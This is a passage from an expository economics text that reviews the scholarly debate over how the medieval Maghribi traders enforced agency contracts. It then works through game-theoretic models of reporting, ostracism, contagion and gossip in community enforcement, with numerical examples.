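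Greif replied largely by counting documents. Of the 745 documents in Gil's larger collection, 29 are court documents. Twelve of these concern trade, and only three record disputes between merchants and overseas agents. Three more might have come from such disputes, so the total is at most six, or 0.8 per cent of the collection. Thirteen court documents concern the estates of dead traders, which by law had to go through a court. Each merchant left only one estate but hired agents throughout his life, so if merchants had routinely sued their agents, those suits should greatly outnumber the estate cases.

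Greif also re-examined Edwards and Ogilvie's examples. He found that four of their five cases of traders having accounts or letters certified concerned estates. They had cited soldiers who enforced a trader's debt, but a ship's crew had sent the soldiers to collect from a Maghribi, and there is no sign that a court was involved. The debtor whose case came before the sultan was probably a Muslim. In his 2012 reply, Greif wrote that all the sources they cite for agency disputes among Maghribis trace back to at most four cases, one of which appears 13 times in their footnotes.

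Greif takes two other figures from Goldberg's dissertation, which analysed the text of a random 15 per cent of about 900 documents. He reports that about 75 per cent of agency relations had no legal contract and that less than one per cent of the text concerns legal action. Goldberg measured the share of text, not the number of relationships, so the 75 per cent figure is accurate only if writers spent about as many words on each kind of arrangement, as Greif assumes. In Greif's own account of her findings, legal action takes up just over one per cent of the material, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

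However, as Greif accepts, a shortage of lawsuits doesn't prove that the courts were weak, just as a shortage of expulsions doesn't prove that nobody feared a boycott. Edwards and Ogilvie also object that papers from Muslim courts were in Arabic script and so were less likely to end up in a store for Hebrew writing. Greif answers that the Geniza contains many documents in Arabic script, including Muslim court papers about property and debts.

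The terms on which the traders hired each other are better evidence. Most used what historians call formal friendship, in which two traders in different cities handled each other's goods without pay. Jewish law made an unpaid agent liable for very little. Some traders chose contracts with more legal protection. But in about a third of the written partnerships for long-distance trade, the merchant declared that the partner acting as agent was as trustworthy as two valid witnesses, giving up most or all of the right to sue him. Few merchants would have given up that right if they relied on the threat of a lawsuit to keep their agents honest. Harbord's second model also helps to explain why agents worked without pay. Traders who act as both merchants and agents for one another can reward an agent's honest service by serving him honestly in return.

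The courts were also weak when traders did use them. One merchant, Yahuda ben Musa, had a partner who avoided him for about ten years without sending accounts or money. Yahuda finally acted in 1085, when he heard that the man was in Fustat. Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payment, and a debtor could escape them by moving to another country. But they also recorded agreements, arranged compromises and made accusations public, as the power of attorney against Yahya did. By doing so, they helped the traders' own penalties work, which may be why the two sides read the same case so differently.

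Edwards and Ogilvie later dropped their original claim that the law was the main safeguard against dishonest agents. According to Greif's web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, their 2009 version placed the law alongside reputation and repeated dealing, and by 2012 they held that the evidence allowed no sensible conclusion about how much the law mattered. In the published *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie still maintain that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, but they now accept that some traders formed "a web of trusted business associates" that helped to enforce contracts informally.

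### Who belonged

The two sides still disagree most about whether the group was closed. Greif's 1989 definition of a coalition included an understanding that merchants would employ only fellow members. Edwards and Ogilvie collected counterexamples, among them Muslims who carried goods overland for Maghribi traders, an oil partnership between Jews and Muslims in Sicily, and a merchant whose flax business supposedly used "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". They argue that none of this trade could have happened if the coalition had been the only protection against theft.

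In his replies, Greif describes closure as a prediction of the model rather than a requirement. An outsider whom no other member will ever hire has as little to lose among the Maghribis as a known cheat, so he needs the same higher wage to keep him honest. In the invented example, with one job in ten ending each month and an even chance of finding work, he costs about 0.25 more than a member. A merchant should therefore hire him only when he can sell the pepper for at least that much more, so there should be some outsiders but not many. This is a sensible reading of the model, but it is looser than the 1989 definition.

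There is some evidence that the Maghribi traders hired agents mainly from their own group. In Greif's sample, about 2 per cent of agents were Muslims. When he checked the references that Edwards and Ogilvie gave, he found between six and ten Muslims and at least 550 Maghribi partners and agents, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.8 per cent, although Jews and Muslims cooperated readily in other kinds of business. In Genoa, by contrast, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18 per cent of what went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Between 1190 and 1192, a third of those involved in the city's long-distance trade were foreigners or came from nearby towns.

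But the two sets of figures measure different things. The Genoese ones include all outsiders, whether they sent goods or carried them, while the Maghribi percentages count only Muslim agents and partners, not Jews from other places. Genoa's evidence also comes from notaries' registers, which exist to record legal contracts, while the Maghribis' comes mostly from private letters. Comparing these sources will tend to make the Genoese look more legalistic, even if both groups behaved alike. Greif agrees that the lack of equivalent records is unfortunate, but suggests that the Genoese left tens of thousands of notarised contracts because the law mattered to them.

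Greif sees Genoa as the individualistic case, in which merchants expected only the victim to punish a cheat and so relied on courts and long-term employment. Other differences fit this view. Among the Maghribis, 71 per cent of traders who appear repeatedly worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 per cent in Genoa. An agent who also had goods in other people's hands had more to lose by cheating, because those people could withhold his money, as the debtors of Yahya's father did. Maghribi relatives usually worked together but kept separate accounts, whereas thirteenth-century Italian families pooled their capital in lasting firms that could offer agents permanent jobs. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the Maghribis also had family firms, and that Italian, German and Dutch merchants also put pressure on defaulters through relatives and friends.

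About 15 per cent of the content of the Geniza letters concerns other traders' conduct. Greif contrasts this with a study of thousands of sixteenth-century letters in the archive of the Brignole, a Genoese merchant family, which found none that told outsiders about a bad deal. However, those letters were written some five hundred years after the Maghribis'. Greif explains the difference by arguing that Jewish and Muslim ideas of shared responsibility led the Maghribis to expect collective punishment, while Christian ideas centred on the individual. This explanation is even more speculative than the comparison. Greif's model depends on the two groups having had different expectations, but it doesn't show that religion produced them.

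The traders often wrote of *ashabuna*, "our companions". Greif took this to mean the Maghribis, while Goldberg thought it covered Arabic-speaking Jewish traders in general. Greif says his main argument would hold for either group. Goldberg's dissertation supports him on enforcement, since she found that merchants relied on their own community more than on the courts to deal with dishonest agents. Her dissertation gives less support to the idea that the Maghribis were a sharply separate group.

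In *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein proposes a way to keep Greif's central idea without that boundary. She treats the coalition as a "bridge and cluster" network, in which a few people connect groups whose members have close ties to one another. Traders in Palermo might know one another well and hear about Fustat mainly through someone like Nahray. A cheat could then face a boycott wherever the news arrived, even if there was no fixed list of members and not every trader knew everything. Bernstein concludes that community enforcement was a core support of the trade even given the critics' facts. Her picture fits the letters better than a single closed group does, since Abun's bad name reached the places where his correspondents lived, and no surviving letter shows it reaching all the others.

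It also fits the fact that Maghribis who settled in Egypt moved more of their business to the Syrian coast after marrying into local Jewish families that already traded there.

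## Whether victims report a cheat

A merchant in Alexandria could turn against Abun ben Sadaqa only because somebody had told him about the missing money. Most models of ostracism, including Greif's, assume that victims report cheating. Using their community of Ann, Bob and Carol, Ali and Miller found that a victim may do better by keeping quiet if the group expels cheats for ever.

### What Bob gains by his silence

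Each of the three pairs meets at random times, on average λ times a month. Nobody outside a pair sees when it meets or what happens. When Ann and Bob meet, each chooses how much effort, a, to put into the other's business. Effort a costs the person making it a² and gives the partner a + a². If both choose the same a, each gains a. If Bob puts in a and Ann does nothing, she gains a + a² and he loses a².

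The temptation g is therefore a², which grows faster than a, the value of an honest deal. Larger deals need a stronger threat, so the highest effort people can sustain measures how well a punishment works.

Ann discounts the future at an interest rate of r a month. If she meets Bob λ times a month on average and gains 1 each time, her future meetings with him are worth λ/r today. With λ = 1 and r = 0.1, that is 10, close to the 9 in the invented trade.

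If only Bob punishes her, Ann stays honest as long as a² ≤ (λ/r) × a. Dividing both sides by a gives a ≤ λ/r, so the highest effort is 10.

Now suppose the group expels cheats permanently, and people who meet have to tell each other everything. If Ann cheats Bob, she can't hide it from Carol, so she loses both partners. The condition becomes a² ≤ 2(λ/r) × a, and the highest effort doubles to 2λ/r, or 20. Bob and Carol keep dealing with each other after they expel Ann, but at an effort of 10, because each now has one partner to lose.

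In reality Ann would hide what she had done. If Bob still reports her, she can cheat Carol too, provided she meets Carol before he does. After discounting, that chance is worth λ/(r + 2λ), or about 0.48, of what she got by cheating Bob, and it lowers the highest effort to 13.2.

But Bob can also choose what to say. Suppose he meets Carol, and she mentions no trouble with Ann. If he tells her about the fraud, they will deal at 10 from then on, which is worth 10 today and 100 in future meetings. If he says nothing, Carol will put in 13.2, because she thinks all is well. Bob can then do nothing for her and collect 13.2 + 13.2², which is about 188. He loses her business afterwards, but he still gets more than the 110 he would get by telling her.

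Bob has a reason not to tell Carol that Ann cheated him, even though he has no objection to Carol punishing Ann. Before the fraud, he would have lost both partners by cheating Carol, but now he would lose only Carol. If he tells her about Ann, she will also learn that he has less reason to behave, and she will trust him with less.

The victim tells the truth only if a + a² is at most 110, which means a is at most 10. Two people can sustain that level without a third, so permanent ostracism adds nothing.

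| Arrangement among three people | Highest effort | With λ = 1 and r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the victim punishes | λ/r | 10 |
| Permanent ostracism, everyone has to tell the truth | 2λ/r | 20 |
| Permanent ostracism, victims always report but cheats hide | (λ/r)(r + 4λ)/(r + 3λ) | 13.2 |
| Permanent ostracism, everyone chooses what to reveal | λ/r | 10 |

### How far the result reaches

Ali and Miller prove the same for communities of any size. If innocent people are to tell each other the truth and shun the guilty forever, nobody can expect to earn more than they would under two-party enforcement.

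The proof puts Bob in a more extreme version of the same position. Suppose that he and Carol put in effort above 10 when both believe that everyone is honest, but everyone except Carol has cheated Bob since he last saw her. If he tells her, they have only each other left to deal with and can sustain an effort of at most 10. If he says nothing, she puts in more than 10 and he gains by cheating her, so he has a reason to lie. Permanent ostracism by definition requires innocent people to tell the truth in every possible situation, so it cannot support effort above 10.

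This is a demanding test. A single fraud creates the situation among three people, but among a hundred it takes 98 frauds, all against the same victim. A community whose members told the truth except after that many frauds against one person wouldn't meet the definition, so the theorem doesn't show how well it would do.

The invented trade suggests that ostracism could work quite well. Suppose Bob has ten partners, each worth 0.9 to him, and Ann cheats him. The other nine are together worth 8.1, and he could gain only 2 by cheating one of them, Carol. If the others would hear about it, he has no reason to cheat her, and so nothing to gain by hiding what Ann did. He would have a reason only after eight partners had cheated him, leaving two worth 1.8 together. Silence is therefore most tempting in groups that already trade as much as the threat of expulsion can support, and in very small groups,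 so on this point a community of a hundred has an advantage over one of three.

The same example shows why Ali and Miller let people adjust their effort. When every trade has the same fixed size, permanent ostracism automatically fails their test. Either the last two honest people can trust each other with a trade of that size, so nobody needed ostracism, or they can't, and the arrangement breaks down once only those two are left.

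Ali and Miller also find that giving people more chances to talk doesn't solve the problem, while paying Bob for his report helps somewhat. But they show that if two partners are alike and treat each other alike while no one cheats, Bob still can't earn more from Carol than he would under the two-party arrangement most favourable to him.

Both partners could also make a public announcement after every meeting. If Ann expects Bob to expose her, she loses nothing by confessing, and if he expects her to confess, he loses nothing by exposing her. But if telling is even slightly burdensome, or one of them speaks before the other, both prefer to keep quiet and then cheat Carol.

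A public record of who met whom, and when, works better. If Carol knows that Ann and Bob met, and they could prove what happened, she can infer from their silence that they are hiding a cheat. Permanent ostracism is then effective again. Partners could create such a record by signing and dating a note before each deal and sending it to a registry. But the registry isn't enough if the note is the only proof, because Ann and Bob would both claim that the deal had gone well.

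### Letting the cheat return

Bob has a motive to stay quiet because he has lost Ann's business for good. If the group will readmit her one day, he still has her future business to protect. If he cheats Carol in the meantime, the group will expel him too, and he may still be in exile when Ann returns.

To show that this can work, Ali and Miller give each person a separate public signal that arrives at a random time, as if the elders drew lots every month. When Ann's signal comes, everyone treats her as innocent again. They prove that some arrangement of this kind supports more cooperation than permanent ostracism whenever

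r < 2λ(n − 3),

where n is the number of people. The condition can't hold with three people. With four people who each meet every other about once a month, it holds for any r below 2, and the example has r = 0.1. If each pair met only once in twenty months, four people would just miss the condition and five would meet it.

The signals have to be separate for each outcast. In their appendix, Ali and Miller show that readmitting all outcasts on the same day does nothing to encourage reporting. Bob would then return when Ann does, so he could cheat Carol without missing any of Ann's business.

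Exile also has to be long, because a short one wouldn't deter cheating. With four people, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, the best average length is about five and a half years. Exile of that length raises the highest effort from 10 to only about 10.6, whereas forced truth-telling would allow 30. With twenty people, the same formulas give about 18 with exile and 190 with forced truth-telling. Much of that gap arises because only the first victim spreads the news in this scheme, so a cheat can defraud many others before the victim reaches them.

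Three people can do better with a scheme that lets the outcast earn her way back by working for a partner who does nothing in return. This resembles the penance that Ali and colleagues proposed, but the cheat has to give up the whole value of being back in good standing, about 278 in the example, which is far more than one free trade. Bob reports her partly because he may be the one who receives that value. The highest effort is then 13.2, the same as if victims always reported. Ali and Miller say the scheme is difficult to extend to four or more people, because members may not know who else knows who is guilty.

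These results suggest one reason why communities forgive cheats, as field researchers often report. If news of cheating spreads by itself, the harshest threat works best, and forgiveness looks like a weakness. If victims have to be willing to speak, forgiveness can help make the threat work. But communities may also forgive because they sometimes punish the wrong person, as in Harbord's account, or because they want the cheat's business back. Any of these reasons, or Abun's innocence, could explain why Nahray took him back.

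### When only one side can cheat

Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, found that the problem of reporting disappears when only one side of a deal can cheat. Suppose Ann sells cloth to Bob. If payment and delivery happen at the same moment, Bob can underpay and Ann can send bad cloth. If Bob has to pay first, only Ann can cheat, because she will keep the cloth if he underpays.

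Sellers now get Bob's money before they send anything, so they have no reason to care how much he has to lose. He can tell Carol that Ann cheated him without making any seller trust him less. Only the sellers need to be kept honest, and buyers do this by reporting cheats.

Ali and Miller compare the arrangements by how much the goods can cost the seller, as a share of their value to the buyer, before cheating becomes worthwhile. Better goods cost a larger share, so a higher limit allows better goods. If both sides can cheat, the limit under two-party enforcement is [λ/(r + λ)]², and permanent ostracism can't raise it. If the buyer pays first and only the victim punishes, the limit is λ/(r + λ). If the seller has B buyers and all of them hear of a fraud at once, it rises to Bλ/(r + Bλ).

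Suppose a buyer and seller meet once every ten months, so that λ = 0.1, and r is also 0.1. The limit is then 0.25 when both sides can cheat and 0.5 when the buyer pays first. With ten buyers who hear of a cheat immediately, it is about 0.91. Slower news lowers this figure because the seller can cheat other buyers before they hear, but letting buyers choose what to report doesn't lower it further.

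This fits Greif's model, in which the merchant hands over the pepper and only the agent can steal. Ali and Miller conclude that Greif's merchants would be willing to warn one another, which he had only assumed. But their result fails when the same people both buy and sell, because someone who has lost partners can hide it and cheat the next time he sells. Many Maghribi traders were both merchants and agents, so by this reasoning victims among them had a motive to stay silent.

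Communities that rely on ostracism can therefore gain by arranging their contracts so that only one side is tempted to cheat. They can settle who performs first, or use the law to hold one side to its promise and rely on gossip to keep the other side honest. For example, supply contracts often let a buyer withhold payment for goods that fall short. Franchise contracts bind franchisees in great detail and the parent company hardly at all, so franchisees can safely warn one another about the company. Bernstein found a similar imbalance in contracts between equipment manufacturers and their suppliers. One manufacturer set up a council where suppliers could talk to each other, even though they were most likely to complain about the manufacturer.

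On this view, courts and ostracism complement each other, and a community with weak courts may still gain a lot if those courts can enforce one simple duty, such as payment on delivery. The formulas also suggest that the side with more to lose should be the one with the chance to cheat. A seller with many customers has more to lose than a customer with few suppliers, so in that market the customers should pay first.

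A buyer who pays first has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to report a cheat either, because in the model his report changes nothing for him. He may stay silent if writing a letter takes an afternoon or if he fears revenge from the seller. Ali and Miller suggest rewarding reports or making it hard for the seller to tell who complained. Rival sellers are less reliable witnesses than buyers, since they may gain from each other's disgrace. *Truth, Lies, and Gossip* (Peters and Fonseca, 2020) reports experiments in which lies were twice as frequent when the people gossiping were competitors.

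### False accusation

In the 2016 model people can hide facts but cannot invent them, so Bob can keep quiet about Ann but can't accuse her of a fraud that never happened. Permanent ostracism fails even under this restriction, and the freedom to lie would only add to the temptations. The restriction also leaves out the danger of false accusations. In the 2022 model people can lie, but buyers who pay first gain nothing by lying as long as they can't use the threat of a lie to get something from the seller.

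*The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) shows how much damage the threat of a report can do. Suppose Ann hires a different carrier each month to deliver goods. A delivery is worth 3 to her and costs the carrier 1 in effort, and she pays him 2 afterwards. She pays because, if she kept the money, he would tell the other carriers, and they would refuse to work for her. With a discount factor of 0.9, she would lose future deliveries worth a net 9 to her, which is more than the 2 she would save.

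Now Bob leaves Ann's goods on the quay and threatens that unless she gives him 1.9, he will tell the other carriers she never pays. Ann has the same reason to pay as before, and Bob gets 1.9 without doing the work, instead of the 1 he would keep after his costs. Every later carrier can do the same, so hiring carriers becomes worthless to Ann. She then no longer minds if they shun her, and she pays nobody. In every equilibrium of Barron and Guo's basic model, no one does any work.

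But how much Ann will pay depends on how much a bad report would hurt her, and a lazy carrier's report hurts as much as a hard-working one's. Investigating whether Ann paid usually doesn't help, because money paid under threat looks the same as money earned. It does help to investigate whether the carrier delivered, if the others then ignore complaints from carriers who didn't. If the investigation is sometimes wrong, carriers have to earn more than enough to make up for their effort, because a shirker still has some chance of being believed.

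Lasting ties between the two people also protect against extortion. If Ann and Bob will deal with each other again, they can be on good terms after an honest delivery and on bad terms if she refuses to pay for one. If they stay on good terms when she refuses a demand he hasn't earned, she can also gain by standing up to him. Barron and Guo find that, with enough patience, such ties can support work that costs up to three times what good terms are worth to each side. Group punishment is therefore safest where the two people in a dispute also have a strong relationship of their own, which is more likely where the same people keep meeting.

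Barron and Guo give the example of General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, where workers in the 1980s got away with absenteeism and drug use by threatening to file grievances. The company eventually closed the plant. Some Airbnb hosts likewise deterred refund requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained.

The complete collapse depends on the assumption that people always carry out their threats. People who strictly prefer to tell the truth wouldn't practise extortion at all. When making a believable threat requires some sacrifice, and more from some people than others, honest work and extortion both occur. The best arrangement then usually gives accusers less power than it would if nobody misused that power, so honest workers do less.

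A second witness should also make lying harder. According to *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 1996), very patient people who report publicly can sustain full cooperation if at least two others observe each person. Ann, Bob and Carol deal in private, so when Ann and Bob disagree about what happened, Carol has only their two accounts to judge by.

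## Why exclusion weakens as the population grows

Even when every victim reports, news takes time to spread, and a cheat can exploit the delay. Suppose Ann lives among N people who are paired at random each month, which game theorists call random matching. After she cheats Bob, everyone who knows refuses to trade with her and tells whoever they are paired with each month, while Ann cheats anyone who hasn't heard.

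When Ann makes her next trade, only Bob knows she cheated him. Each month, everyone who knows tells one new person and Ann cheats another, so the number who know grows to three, then seven, then 15. Before her t-th trade after cheating Bob, 2ᵗ − 1 people know, until everyone does. Her chance of meeting someone who hasn't heard is 1 − (2ᵗ − 1)/(N − 1), and each such meeting brings her 3. With δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 10 to her, with 1 coming this month and 9 from later months.

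| Population | Later trades before everyone knows | Value of always cheating | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 32 | 4 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 18.2 | 10 |

Cheating starts to pay at about 25 people. If everyone heard at once, Ann would get 3 and nothing more, whatever the population.

The doubling rule overstates how fast news of Ann's cheating spreads, and so how well exclusion works, because it ignores meetings between people who already know. These meetings become common once many people have heard. A rough allowance for them raises the value of cheating among 16 people from 8.6 to between 9.5 and 10, and cheating becomes profitable at a population of a little under 20.

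If each person has one conversation a month, the number of people who have heard a rumour can at most double each month, so reaching all N people takes at least log₂ N months. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that it very probably takes no more than a fixed multiple of that, even if the person the rumour concerns never passes it on. While few people know the rumour, they mostly meet people who don't, so their number grows exponentially. Once most people know it, those who don't mostly meet people who do, so their number shrinks just as fast.

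Because the delay grows with the logarithm of N, each doubling of the population gives Ann only about one more month, so a small increase in patience can offset a large increase in population. With δ = 0.99, honesty is worth 100. Always cheating is worth about 26 among 1,000 people, and would be worth only about 82 among eight billion if that many people could pair off at random every month.

### Cooperation among strangers

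The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that contagion, in which anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone, can sometimes sustain cooperation even when people know only what has happened to them.

After Ann cheats Bob, each of them cheats someone else the next month. Those four cheat four more, and so on. This is the same doubling as before, so the table also shows what Ann can expect if she sets off a contagion. The collapse reaches her as fast as gossip would, but people learn from it only that somebody cheated.

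Roughly 1/(1 − δ) future trades matter to a person, which is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Ann stays honest if a collapse would reach her early in those trades. Wolitzky's condition is that (1 − δ) log N is close to zero, which he calls quite permissive.

But Bob may not want to cheat others in turn. Suppose he trades honestly for one more month before he starts cheating. The population then has three cheats at the end of that month instead of four. Their number doubles monthly, so he delays the collapse by about 0.4 of a month. A month among honest partners is worth 3 to a cheat, so the delay is worth at most about 1.2 to him. By trading honestly he gives up the temptation of 2, so in the invented trade he cheats. If the temptation were only 0.5, the delay would be worth about 0.6 to a very patient Bob, and he would keep trading honestly. Ann could then cheat without causing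 much further cheating.

Kandori dealt with this by assuming that anyone who trades honestly with a cheat loses so much that Bob wouldn't risk it. But in a large population, Bob is unlikely to meet the one other cheat. Pei (2023) points out in the lecture slides *Community Enforcement Models with Complete Information* that the loss would therefore have to become implausibly large as the population grows. He adds that a single defection destroys all cooperation for good.

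Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, got around both problems by making the punishment milder. Suppose a public lottery is held each month, and after certain results everyone forgets the past and goes back to honest trade. This reduces both what Ann loses by starting a contagion and what Bob gains by slowing one. Ellison sets the odds so that someone who has met only honest people is indifferent between honesty and cheating. Bob, who has met a cheat, then prefers to cheat, because his cheating makes less difference when someone else is already cheating. People don't need the lottery if they keep, say, all their January trades separate from the rest, so that a fraud in one January affects only later Januaries.

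Ellison concluded that contagion doesn't require people to be excessively patient and can survive small amounts of noise. It is less stable when noise grows with the population. If one person in a thousand cheats by mistake each month, a community of 20 has a mistake about once in four years and may recover before the next one. A city of 20,000 has about 20 mistakes a month, so a new contagion starts as soon as an amnesty ends.

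Contagion also works poorly when only one side of a trade can cheat, even though victims are readier to report cheating under that arrangement. A buyer who received bad cloth last month has no reason to refuse this month's seller, who is probably honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solved this with a timetable that, according to Pei's slides, has three phases. In the first, which is long, cheated buyers do nothing. In the second, sellers cheat openly and buyers put up with it. In the third, trade is honest for ever. A buyer who was cheated in the first phase stops buying at the start of the second, when she can believe that the cheating began long ago and has spread so widely that her refusal makes little difference. The mathematics is sound, but it's hard to imagine a town adopting such a timetable.

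### A few habitual cheats

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a common view that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups because people can see how others behave. On this view, larger groups, where people know less, can rely on contagion. Ellison had already pointed out that contagion would not support cooperation if even one player were "crazy" and always cheated, and he thought it fairly implausible that everyone in a large population is rational.

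*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020) studies a population in which nobody can recognise anyone else and each person has some small chance of being someone who always cheats. It proves that cooperation among the rest disappears as the population grows, however patient they are. The result covers every equilibrium, so it rules out contagion, in which people who have been cheated start cheating others, as well as cleverer schemes.

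Suppose a population of 1,000 has ten habitual cheats, and Ann starts behaving like one. Everyone else then has the same experience as if there were eleven habitual cheats, including Ann. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being a habitual cheat, the chance of exactly ten is about 12.6 per cent and the chance of eleven is about 11.4 per cent. People who punished whenever there were eleven would often be punishing a chance outcome, but tolerating eleven would let Ann cheat freely. Either way, her own choice hardly changes how others treat her, so she takes the extra 2 every month, and everyone else reasons the same way.

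The theorem also limits what people can gain. In the invented trade, where each person has a 1 per cent chance of being a habitual cheat, the average gain can't exceed about 0.44 a month among 1,000 people, 0.14 among 10,000 and 0.04 among 100,000, compared with nearly 1 if all the others were honest. The formula gives no useful limit for 100 people, because a group that size has one habitual cheat on average and one more makes a large difference.

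Ann can hide only because nobody knows how many habitual cheats there are. If everyone knew there were exactly ten, an eleventh could set off the punishment. The proof also relies on people being strangers. In the same year, 2020, Joyee Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that sufficiently patient strangers can reach almost any mutually beneficial outcome, and *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) cites both results. The two don't conflict, because their theorem assumes that everybody is rational and lets patience grow while the population stays fixed.

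An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020), mentions that people can get around this problem by splitting into smaller groups and trading only within them, though they then give up some gains from trade. A city of 10,000 strangers might do better as a hundred separate markets, even if the best buyer for a given ox is usually in another market.

### Knowing people without talking about them

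Villagers and merchants usually recognise one another, so if Ann cheats Bob, he can refuse to deal with her and still deal honestly with Carol. If Bob and Ann meet often, he needs no one else's help to enforce their agreements. Each pair can do the same, and a few habitual cheats spoil only their own relationships.

In a population of N, however, any two people meet on average once every N − 1 months, so in the invented trade their relationship is worth 9/(N − 1). Theorists measure the problem by (1 − δ)N, the population divided by the number of future trades that matter to each person. With δ = 0.9, this measure is 1 for a population of 10 and 100 for a population of 1,000. When it is small, everyone can expect to meet everyone else often enough to care about each relationship.

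In a large population, other people have to help punish cheats. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky asked whether they could do so if everyone recognises and remembers their partners but nobody talks. They found that if each person has a small chance of being a habitual cheat, the average gain falls towards zero as (1 − δ)N grows, where N is the population size and δ is how much people value the next period's gains relative to the current period's.

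Punishing everybody fails, as it does among strangers, so the punishment has to single Ann out. Bob seldom sees her again, so third parties must punish her, and without talk they can learn about her only from how their own partners behave. A partner either trades honestly or cheats, which gives one bit of information a month, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Keeping track of N people takes about N bits, because each person's conduct is a separate question, so the information takes about N months to arrive. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins a hundred months from now is worth about 0.0003 today, which is too little to deter anyone from taking 2.

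A single yes-or-no answer can depend on many people's conduct, as an election result depends on every voter, but each person rarely changes it. Majority rule gives the average voter the most influence, and even then the chance of deciding a vote among N people is only about 1/√N, or roughly 3 per cent among a thousand. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof extends this to any number of yes-or-no answers. If Carol has received k answers, the average person's conduct can affect what she has seen by an amount proportional to √(k/N).

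The theorem concerns very large populations, and the formula in its proof is loose. If one person in a hundred is a habitual cheat and δ is 0.9, the formula rules out full honesty in the invented trade only once the population passes about 17,000, whereas two-party enforcement fails with only five partners. The theorem doesn't establish how well a silent community of a few hundred could do.

Outside information helps only if it grows with the population. Wolitzky reports that cooperation still fails in silent communities even if everyone learns each month what, say, ten randomly chosen people last did. Suppose an elder watches some randomly chosen traders each month and everyone shuns those he catches. Ann loses 9 if he catches her, so he must watch at least two traders in nine to deter a theft worth 2. That means nine people in a village of 40, but 222 in a town of 1,000. If δ were 0.99,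 Ann would lose 99 by being expelled, and watching about 20 of the thousand would be enough.

People who trade in pairs can turn a known cheat away. That is harder with goods that everyone shares, such as a well that anyone may draw from. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) found that cooperation in large populations can collapse even when members recognise one another, if people who always behave in the same way earn more than the average whatever the others do. Their example is voluntary contributions to public goods. According to Wolitzky's survey, trade in pairs among people who recognise one another doesn't meet this condition. The hunters in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's parable avoided the problem by sending slackers away from the shared meat.

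### What talking adds

Cooperation returns if partners can talk before they trade. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simpler scheme, each person keeps a blacklist of everyone she believes has cheated an honest partner. When two people meet, they compare lists, and each trades honestly unless the other is listed. This works when (1 − δ) log N is small, which is a far weaker requirement than (1 − δ)N being small. Going from 1,000 people to a million multiplies N by a thousand but only doubles log N.

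| Situation | What must be small |
|---|---|
| Only the victim punishes | (1 − δ)N |
| Strangers use contagion, and everyone is rational | (1 − δ) log N |
| Strangers, some of whom are habitual cheats | N itself; patience doesn't help |
| People recognise one another but don't talk, and some are habitual cheats | (1 − δ)N |
| People recognise one another and gossip, and some are habitual cheats | (1 − δ) log N |

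Gossip warns the community no sooner than contagion would, but it lets people pass on many names in a single conversation, so they learn quickly who cheated and needn't punish anyone else. Cooperation would still fail in large populations if each person could choose from only a few fixed messages, such as "trade is good" or "trade is bad". People need messages long enough to give the standing of a sizeable share of the population one by one. A thousand traders, each either in or out of favour, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of standing.

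If a group blacklists everyone who refuses honest trade, Carol might be blacklisted for punishing Ann. The group can avoid this by listing only people who cheat a partner who was honest with them. Cooperation is harder to sustain if Carol hears so many bad reports that she thinks Dan is the only other honest person left. She and Dan meet only about once every N − 1 months, so she gains by cheating him, much as Bob gained by cheating Carol in Ali and Miller's group of three. Carol is very unlikely to come to believe this when habitual cheats are rare, but cooperation can also unravel if people fear that others might believe it.

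Sugaya and Wolitzky's full solution begins with a month in which everyone has a chance to show that they are honest, and trade continues only if enough people do. If someone later cheats because they hadn't heard that enough people were honest, the others excuse them. People report truthfully because what they say about someone else doesn't affect their own earnings. The model also assumes that habitual cheats are selfish but not malicious, so nobody spreads false rumours out of spite.

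If everyone hears gossip at once, the condition no longer depends on the size of the population. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper about groups of AI language models, proves this for a game in which one person at a time can give up c so that another gains b. Honest public gossip sustains giving if the discount factor is at least c/b. In the invented trade, each person gives up something worth 2 to its owner and 3 to the other, so c/b is 2/3, the same discount factor that two steady partners needed.

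The route that news takes can matter as well as its speed. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) proved that when people see and talk to only their neighbours, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays in one piece when any one person is removed. If two towns communicate only through a single merchant, he can cheat in one and keep the news from the other. He loses that power if a second merchant also carries news between the towns, even if the population stays the same. The Maghribi network that Bernstein describes, with clusters joined by a few well-connected traders, would be most vulnerable where only one trader joined two clusters.

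Gossip may also be patchy, so people hear about only a few of a partner's past deals. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, modelled this in an infinite population with a few people who don't respond to incentives. They found that such people undermine contagion, and suggested that this is why players in laboratory experiments don't behave as they would under contagion. In their model, whether partial news can replace contagion depends on the stakes of the trade.

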